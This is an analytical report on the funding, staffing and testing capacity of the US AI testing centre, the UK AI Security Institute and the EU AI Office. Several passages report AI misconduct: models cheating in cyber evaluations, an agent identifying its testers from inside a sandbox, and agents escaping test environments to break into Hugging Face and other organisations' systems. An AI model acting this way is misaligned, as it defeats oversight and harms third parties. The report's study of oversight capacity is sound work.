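The administration asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026) to NIST's advisory committee. The Institute for Progress gives the request as $27 million. The request is very close to the price of the limited centre.

Officials prepared the request, an increase of more than 150%, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. The increase looked generous when they proposed it, but by the time Congress considered it, the request was based on the previous generation of models. The institute describes the new models as a marked jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks without human help. After their release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the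 Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an improvised meeting.

The budget calendar makes this likely to happen again. According to Gates and Szakal, the Commerce Department sends its 2028 request to the White House budget office during fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. The money would be available at least a year later, in October 2027 at the earliest. On METR's trend since 2023, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows nearly sevenfold in a year.

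Congress has not settled the 2027 budget, and the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* summary gives NIST $1.3 billion, 29.6% less than in 2026. Most of that cut falls on projects that members of Congress had picked for their own districts and states, but Gates and Szakal's figures also show funding for NIST's laboratory programmes falling by 14%, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its version in November, and its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summary gives NIST $1.1 billion. Neither summary has a line for the centre, which has no increase as of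 early December.

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a basis in law and another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The flat sum makes even less allowance for growth than the plan in the worked example, where managers added 40 places a year.

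The bill's main sponsor, the Republican representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". According to Roll Call, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it and said that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which in this case was $20 million.

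Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The House Science Committee's record shows that members agreed by voice vote at the same afternoon session to give the centre another duty, assessing trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. The money and staff for this extra work would have to come later.

### Pre-release testing and the centre's loss of influence

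An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies let the government examine certain models before release. This created a lot of new testing work, but President Trump gave the leading role to agencies other than the centre. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are in charge of developing a classified test of cyber abilities, and models that reach a set threshold on it become "covered frontier models". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government then asks companies for access for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive the model. The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

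The threshold is secret, so outsiders can't say how many models the government has to test. METR's log gives a rough upper estimate. At one and a half frontier models a month and 30 days each, testers would be working on one or two models at a time on average, and more whenever several companies release at once. The number of models to test is likely to rise even if companies don't release more of them, because a growing share of new releases will reach a fixed threshold as models improve. Since each company can go ahead after 30 days, testers who are short of time will have to test less thoroughly instead of letting a queue build up.

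The centre was meanwhile losing influence. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

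Republican Senator Ted Budd objected to that last decision. The letter in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that published tests help outside researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The halt in publishing also makes the centre's capacity harder to judge. Congress has to choose a budget without reports that would let it compare the number or depth of this year's tests with last year's.

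The centre also had little influence when the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and then held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its staff seem to have tested the blocked Anthropic model a few days beforehand, and its new director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on the outcome, which the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over and settled among themselves.

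Fall resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also acted as the centre's director. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, cited two former officials as saying that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

### Money or authority

Transformer argues that more money alone would not fix this, because nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has to act on the centre's findings. A larger budget would pay for better tests, but officials could keep ignoring them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, perhaps "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

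A bill, H.R. 9363, would protect the centre from an administration that wanted to close it. It would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more powers. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and put the centre in charge of licensing the private organisations that audit AI models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

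The Associated Press reports an opposite hope, that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because Cabinet members and White House staff made the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6, and a testing office with their attention would find it easier to get its results used. Critics answer that officials may soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry or the president. The centre has taken on that risk, and its publications have stopped, but its appropriation is still $10 million.

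Authority explains the events of 2026 better than money does, since a budget of $84 million would not have prevented the removal of a director or the halt in publication. But the centre was already short of money when it published freely and had the companies' cooperation. Its budget was then about $10 million a year, which the Institute for Progress estimated was well below the cost of even a limited version of its job. Even with new legal powers, the centre would still need money to pay people to run the tests.

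### Hiring the experts

Even if Congress granted $84 million, the centre would have to find about 185 people, many with skills that AI companies pay far more for.

The government had tried a broad recruitment drive before. Biden's executive order of October 2023 started what the White House called an AI talent surge, and by July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires across the government. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many employees who were still on probation. Probation covers the first year or two in a federal job, so such cuts fall hardest on recent recruits. The testing institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March the administration closed 18F, a team of roughly 90 that built software for other agencies. It is unclear how many of the AI hires left in these months.

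By December 2025 the same administration was recruiting technologists again. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, announced the US Tech Force, with cohorts of 1,000 fellows who work in federal agencies for one or two years. Most large agencies were to get teams of about 30 to 40. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which calls the recruiting effort largely a success. But the think tank doesn't say how many fellows are actually at work. Agencies have to pay the fellows' salaries from their own budgets. The think tank suggests that Congress contribute $50 million to cover a third of the salaries, which implies an average of about $150,000 per fellow.

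Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. Ordinary federal salaries stop at $195,200, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, according to the Institute for Progress. Agencies can offer bonuses of up to 50% with special approval, but salary and bonuses together generally cannot exceed $250,600, which limits an engineer at the top of the ordinary scale to a 28% bonus. If the centre paid everyone that much, its staff would cost 28% more than the institute assumed and still earn about half the industry median. NIST also has special pay scales for senior scientists, which the institute's plan relies on for team leaders.

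Slow hiring is a smaller problem than it used to be. Agencies can skip many of the usual steps for technical AI jobs until 2028, and the America First Policy Institute thinks attracting good candidates is now harder than selecting them. Someone who moves from an AI company may have to sell most of their technology shares as well as take the pay cut. Burns's dismissal after four days is unlikely to have reassured others considering the same move.

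The think tank also proposes a reserve of experts who would keep their company jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. This could bring in people who would not accept a federal salary. The drawback for a testing office is that many of the best candidates work for the companies whose models it tests.

The Tech Force would have trouble keeping up with growing work even if it filled every place. With 1,000 new fellows a year, each staying for two years, the total would reach 2,000 in the second year and stay there, because each new cohort would only replace the one leaving.

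## The UK AI Security Institute and the rising cost of a test

The British government gave its AI Security Institute (AISI) several times the American centre's budget and relaxed some civil service rules so it could hire specialists. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began with a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who said that the pace of AI development surprised even them. The government put an initial £100 million into a taskforce that year. In November Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

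### Money, pay and staff

AISI says it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. At the exchange rate The New York Times uses, £66 million is about $89 million. That is about nine times the American centre's regular 2026 funding of $10 million, or six times if the centre's loan is counted. It is also slightly more than the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thought a fully equipped American centre would need.

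In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This would bring the institute's budget to £126 million a year if spread over two years, or £96 million a year if spread over four.

For technical jobs, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality, sponsor their visas and add a "technical talent allowance" to the civil service salary. Policy and operations staff have to meet the usual nationality rules. Security vetting limits the benefit of hiring from abroad, because the common levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest level usually requires ten years. A researcher who has just arrived may have to wait before doing some of the most sensitive work.

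AISI's pay is high only by British government standards. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the ordinary American federal pay scale. Many turned down far larger offers from AI companies. So AISI probably outgrew the American centre because it had the money to create more posts and could recruit abroad, not because it paid each person more.

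AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times counted "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but that figure probably excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams.

### More than 30 models in two years

AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That is a little over one a month, no faster than the American centre, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

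The two counts measure different things, though. AISI's methods include automatically marked questions, simulated computer networks, attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards, and experiments with human volunteers. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions one study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. Much of AISI's extra money has evidently gone into research and more thorough tests.

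In 2026 AISI published results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and several Chinese models, including Kimi K3, which it tested with the American centre. It keeps much of its other research private, so this list is a minimum. Some models also need retesting. After AISI reported on Mythos Preview, Anthropic supplied a newer version, which did better.

### How long to let a model try

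An AI agent reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, and a tester has to decide how many it may use before the run stops. A low limit keeps tests cheap and comparable, but it can also make a model look weak when the model has only run out of tokens. AISI published a briefing on this problem, *More compute, more capability*, in July 2026.

The technical paper behind it is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five public tests, with ten runs per task. In five of those runs the model was told whether its answers were right, and in the other five only that the answer had been saved. It could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself.

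| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

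A bigger budget helped a lot on only two of the five tests, and on those the gain varied widely between models. The briefing reports a more dramatic-sounding rise of about 25% for software, but that compares 10 million tokens with 1 million, and many testers of software skills already allow far more than 1 million.

The case is stronger for cyber attacks. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from ten models on 71 of AISI's own cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at that limit, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only in runs of more than 10 million tokens. The models always learned whether they had succeeded, which makes persistence more useful. That feedback seems fair, since a real attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked.

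The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimates time horizons as METR does, but for cyber tasks and at 80% success instead of 50%. For the strongest models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For example, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double in just under three months if the trend were 60% steeper.

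The 14-hour estimate is rough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described the task suite in May. The longest task then took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour estimate extends the curve past nearly all the evidence. It is much more certain that a larger token budget raises the estimate, because AISI saw models solve tasks at 50 million tokens that they had failed at 10 million.

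### The computing bill

Longer tasks also need more computing. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a human takes, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. By this formula, doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by between about 1.6 and 2. The formula is provisional because AISI's rough examples rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one.

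An evaluation still costs surprisingly little. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, according to *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. At the average price, those 535 runs would cost about $5,350.

If this cost grew in step with the length of the tasks that models can complete, and that length doubled every 4.7 months, one evaluation would cost about $31,000 after a year, $184,000 after two and $1.1 million after three. Evaluating 15 models in the third year would cost about $16 million, nearly a fifth of AISI's £66 million budget. Falling token prices would delay this, but the estimate covers only cyber, which is one of several subjects AISI tests. Computing does not strain AISI's budget today,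 but it could become a large expense within a normal spending plan.

Testers can save some of the money. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* shows that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens are enough to tell one generation of models from the next. But it also reports that predicting which new tasks a new model would solve was hard, and this is often what a security tester most needs to know. The security company Irregular, AISI's partner in the March study, suggests looking for the budget at which each success costs least. This would show a tester where extra tokens start to be wasted, but a government attacking a valuable target might be willing to pay more per success.

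### Expert time and worn-out tests

The time people spend on a test is harder to cut. To find out how long a task takes a human, AISI has to pay experts to attempt it or ask them to estimate. It has timed people on just over a third of its cyber tasks, and has only a few timings for the six longest. One of its simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Timing five experts on it would take about 100 hours of skilled work before AISI tested any model.

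Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth whenever AISI removed the limit. The limit understates what the models can do, but AISI kept it partly because without it the models succeeded so often that their time horizons couldn't be calculated. The remedy is longer tasks, which take more expert hours to build and to time.

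Better safeguards also make testing more work. In the trends report, AISI describes two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the second model's safeguards as the first's. This is good for the public, but testers have to put in that extra effort to find out whether the safeguards can be broken. AISI has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

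### Models that cheat or recognise the test

A test score is useful only if the model got it without cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), these covered five models with 475 runs each, or 2,375 runs in total. At ten minutes per run, checking them all by hand would take about 400 hours. AISI has built software to help staff search the run records, so the real figure is probably lower, but someone still has to judge the doubtful runs.

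A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In April AISI placed an AI agent, OpenClaw, inside an isolated test system and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was. Testers therefore have to spend time making a test look real or checking whether the model detected it, although this result does not show that models change their behaviour in AISI's ordinary tests.

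Keeping tests contained also takes staff time. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents with access to the open internet had been acting against real people and organisations without permission. AISI then investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through other people's software, and changed the security of its test systems. On 1 October it said that some of this work remained. The work doesn't add to the number of models tested, but AISI can't responsibly run stronger agents without it.

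### Budget growth and capability growth

AISI's technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and May 2026. In its trends report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, an eightfold rise in two years. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time, counted from late 2024, to 4.7 months, which would give a 34-fold rise over two full years. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

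A task that is twice as long doesn't take twice as many people to set up, run and mark, and much of the work is software that AISI can reuse, so it would be wrong to conclude that AISI needs eight or 34 times its old staff. There is also no sign of a queue for the best-known models. Early access helped AISI publish its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The comparison shows how risky a fixed annual sum is. A planner using the November 2025 estimate would have expected task length to grow 2.8-fold in a year, while the February estimate implies 5.9-fold. AISI had better data than almost anyone, and its estimate still changed that much in three months. The clearest sign of strain is in the tests. By May, an institute with about 100 technical staff had six long cyber tasks and two simulated networks, and the newest Mythos Preview had solved every one at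 least some of the time.

Growth may speed up again. AISI wrote in a letter that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is accelerating development. The prime minister read the letter to MPs, and Byrne (2026) quotes it in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

### Access by agreement

Beaumont writes that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks exposed dozens of weaknesses, including new methods that bypassed safeguards across many kinds of request. Xander Davies, who leads one of AISI's teams, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what the team finds and report back.

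But companies give AISI access voluntarily. It has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding powers, the government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

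AISI's access to models can also depend on the US government. A minister said in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. In the same debate, another member said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who wasn't a US citizen. More money for AISI would not protect its access from such an order.

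AISI can test models with public weights without asking anyone, and these models are becoming more important to test. In 2026 AISI found that the leading ones trailed the frontier in cyber ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. For other models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government would consider a law requiring testing before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Such a law would make access more secure, but AISI would need more staff to test models from companies that don't currently volunteer.

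## The EU AI Office and the enforcement of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that its American and British counterparts lack. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies can build into many products. All providers of these models must keep documentation on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, its provider must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and report serious incidents.

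These duties began in August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For the first year the Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has had much stronger powers, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider has to give the evaluators access, including to source code. The Office can order a provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to take a model off the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

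To use these powers, the Office needs people to read the documents and run the evaluations.

### One office, two enforcement units

Published staff numbers for the Office range from 36 to 145, because some cover a single unit and others cover the whole Office. In February 2024, the Commission planned for about 100 people, 80 of them new recruits (Euronews, 2024). By May it was promising more than 140 for the opening on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Six months after the opening, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, counted only about 85 in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024).

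Three later counts show steady growth. One comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, another from a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and the third from a Commission official quoted in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

| Date | Whole office | People working on the Act | Source |
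|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 (plan) | more than 140 | not given | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 | Voss |
| September 2025 | more than 125 | not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 in the safety unit alone | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in the safety unit, 34 in the regulation and compliance unit | Soares |

The Office therefore took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its first day. It also missed its September 2025 goal of recruiting another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160.

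*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lowest figure, which almost certainly describes the safety unit, which checks how the most advanced models handle risks such as cyberattacks. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 people for the safety and compliance units together, one fewer than Soares. Staff turnover could explain such small differences. Roughly half of the Office's staff therefore work in the two enforcement units. The other four units cover areas such as robotics, health care and innovation, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

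The Commission proposed 38 more enforcement staff, but Soares notes that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 contract positions to open in the two units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, with one figure rounded. The Office began enforcing with about 72 people, and if it fills every new post it will have about 110 in the two units by the end of 2027. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), wrongly presented the 38 as an expansion already under way when enforcement began.

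### Why recruitment takes so long

The AI Office had 85 people in December 2024, although the Commission had known since spring that it wanted about 140. Money partly explains the shortfall, which was not a forecasting error. The EU adopted its seven-year budget plan for 2021 to 2027 before ChatGPT existed, and the Commission told Euronews that this plan contained no additional financing for the Office. According to Transformer, the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of what the British institute started with.

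Pay is another obstacle. Transformer found AI Office job postings with salaries from $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these are good salaries by academic standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Before tax, the top AI Office salary in those postings is about 60% of the British institute's normal maximum. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

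Recruits also have to be EU citizens, whereas the British institute can hire much more widely. Baneth also describes an unwritten expectation that the staff reflect the EU's 27 member countries. This shrinks a pool that is already small because many European AI experts have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Finally, hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, for example, closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following September. The Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only around the time enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

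The Office has still managed to hire some strong candidates. Early members of the safety unit came from the University of Oxford, Google and the British institute. But at least two of the Office's staff left for similar employers in 2025, and replacing each one takes months.

### More duties from the AI Omnibus

In September 2025, Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the AI Office, more than the number of people now in its two enforcement units. The comparison is crude because writing a guideline is a one-time task while supervising a company is ongoing, and because some duties fall to the Office's other units.

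One of the Office's permanent tasks is checking whether companies follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes how to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Meta has not, so the Office has to examine whatever other method Meta uses to comply. The Commission has warned companies that haven't signed to expect more requests for information.

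The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, then enlarged the Office's job. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The Office now supervises AI products as well as models if the same company makes both, with some exceptions for national authorities. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these products, it enforces the Act's bans on harmful practices and its rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI. The Omnibus also lets the Office set up a sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

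Supervising products makes the Office's workload depend on how many people use them, as well as on how many companies provide models. There are only a few dozen significant model providers, and their number may grow slowly, but any user of a product such as ChatGPT might complain. The Office has opened separate channels for complaints from the public and businesses, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other companies' models. If complaints rise in proportion to use, this part of the work could grow by more than half each year, as ChatGPT's user numbers recently did.

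The Commission planned extra staff for the new duties, but the duties began before the staff were in place. In November 2025 it wanted 53 people (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). By July 2026 the number of additional employees was 38. The other 15 may be posts that the Commission meant to fill by moving its own officials, as it had planned for 20 of the first 100.

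Giving the work to one office should save some effort overall, because it can examine a chatbot once for the whole EU. Christoph points out that European privacy law relies on 27 national authorities, some of them understaffed, and that this has slowed enforcement. But the single office needs enough staff, because no national authority will do the work for it.

### Would 160 supervisors be enough?

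The best-known target for the Office is 160 staff by 2030. Christoph attributes it to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI. In September, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) credited the same number to an open letter from eight think tanks. The number probably comes from the report, which Christoph was already citing in May.

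AI Founders compares the 160 with the 36 people in the safety unit. But the compliance unit also supervises general-purpose models, so the 71 people in both units could be the right starting point. If staff grow at a constant rate from s people in 2026 to 160 in 2030, the yearly growth rate is (160/s)^(1/4) − 1.

| Staff in 2026 | Yearly growth needed | Time for staff to double |
|---|---|---|
| 71 (both units) | about 22% | 3.4 years |
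| 36 (safety unit) | about 45% | 1.9 years |

The target of 160 staff by the end of 2030 is surprisingly modest from a base of 71. Voss counted about 30 people working on the Act in December 2024. If they were in roughly the same two units as the 71, those units more than doubled their staff in the next 19 months. If the Commission fills the posts planned for 2027, the staff would need to grow by only 13% a year after that to reach the target.

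In December 2024, Voss asked for more staff, and much sooner, with over 200 people in these two units by the end of 2025. He based the number on the 200 staff the Commission had promised for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The comparison is a fair argument about priorities, but it is not based on a count of the tasks and the hours they take.

Whether 160 people would be enough depends on which kind of work grows. The next table starts with 71 people and assumes that each piece of work continues to take the same staff time. Its two higher growth rates are the recent rates for reported AI incidents and ChatGPT's users.

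| If the workload grows each year by | By 2030 it multiplies by | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 71 |
| 22% | 2.3 | about 160 |
| 55%, like reported incidents | 5.8 | about 410 |
| 60%, like ChatGPT's users | 6.6 | about 465 |

None of these is a forecast, because growth in use will probably slow before 2030 and software can help staff sort complaints. The calculation also assumes that 71 people were enough in 2026, which the critics deny. But it does show that 160 people could supervise a fairly stable group of companies and would fall far behind if complaints and incidents kept growing at their recent pace. The target predates the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. A target for 2030 would be more useful if it came with a rule for raising it, such as a set number of staff per provider and per hundred complaints.

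### National authorities and certifiers

The Office is responsible for only part of the Act. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including most of those the Act calls high-risk because they could seriously affect people's safety or rights. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, each country is supposed to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance authority can demand documents, test systems already on sale and impose fines.

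The governments had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities. That September, 31 civil society organisations complained in an open letter, EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), that almost none had done so. Seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list included contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin. Some governments may have chosen an authority that wasn't on the list, though being listed doesn't mean an authority has staff. In August 2026, the Commission was still reminding governments to name their authorities and fund them properly.

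There is even less information about the certifiers, known as notified bodies. Neither Marcelin's briefing nor the Commission's August statement gives their number. The Act appointed the European Data Protection Supervisor as a notified body for certain high-risk systems, as the supervisor told members of the European Parliament in a speech (EDPS (2026)). The supervisor's office also checks the AI systems that EU institutions use. Without a count of certifiers and of the systems they will have to assess, nobody can tell whether companies will have to queue for approval.

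Technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to meet the Act's requirements, are also late. In 2025, parts of industry cited the late standards to argue for a delay. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) held industry mainly responsible for the late standards and therefore called the argument especially regrettable.

Through the Omnibus, the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed making the delay depend on whether the standards and certifiers were ready, so a lack of capacity influenced the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times also blames fears about Europe's competitiveness for the slow implementation.

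Postponing the rules for high-risk systems prevents a backlog by delaying the work, but the people those systems affect must wait longer for protection. The authorities get sixteen more months to prepare for stand-alone systems, which will help only if they use the time to hire. If a national authority needs as long as the AI Office to find specialists, it should be recruiting now.

### The first information requests

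The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The questions covered safety and copyright, and providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional ones. Christoph had recommended such an early round because it gives the Office a basic picture of every company and shows where compliance is weak.

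Sending 30 letters takes much less work than checking the answers. The Office has 72 people in the two units, or between two and three per provider, and they have other duties too. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for strong enforcement, told Soares that the Office should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, though it would leave smaller providers with little supervision.

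The Office's first difficult cases arose that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the Office had found the documents volunteered by both companies insufficient and had then sent them requests about the incidents.

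By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

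Four months without a fine is weak evidence of understaffing. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first cases within months but fined nobody in the first year, even with a larger and more experienced team. The law may also limit enforcement more than staffing does. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and experts disagree about whether it covers the incidents at all. Fines can also provoke political backlash. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

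### The Commission's defence

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answered the criticism before the new powers took effect. She told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission department that includes the Office. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission has also proposed more staff and sent its first requests within weeks.

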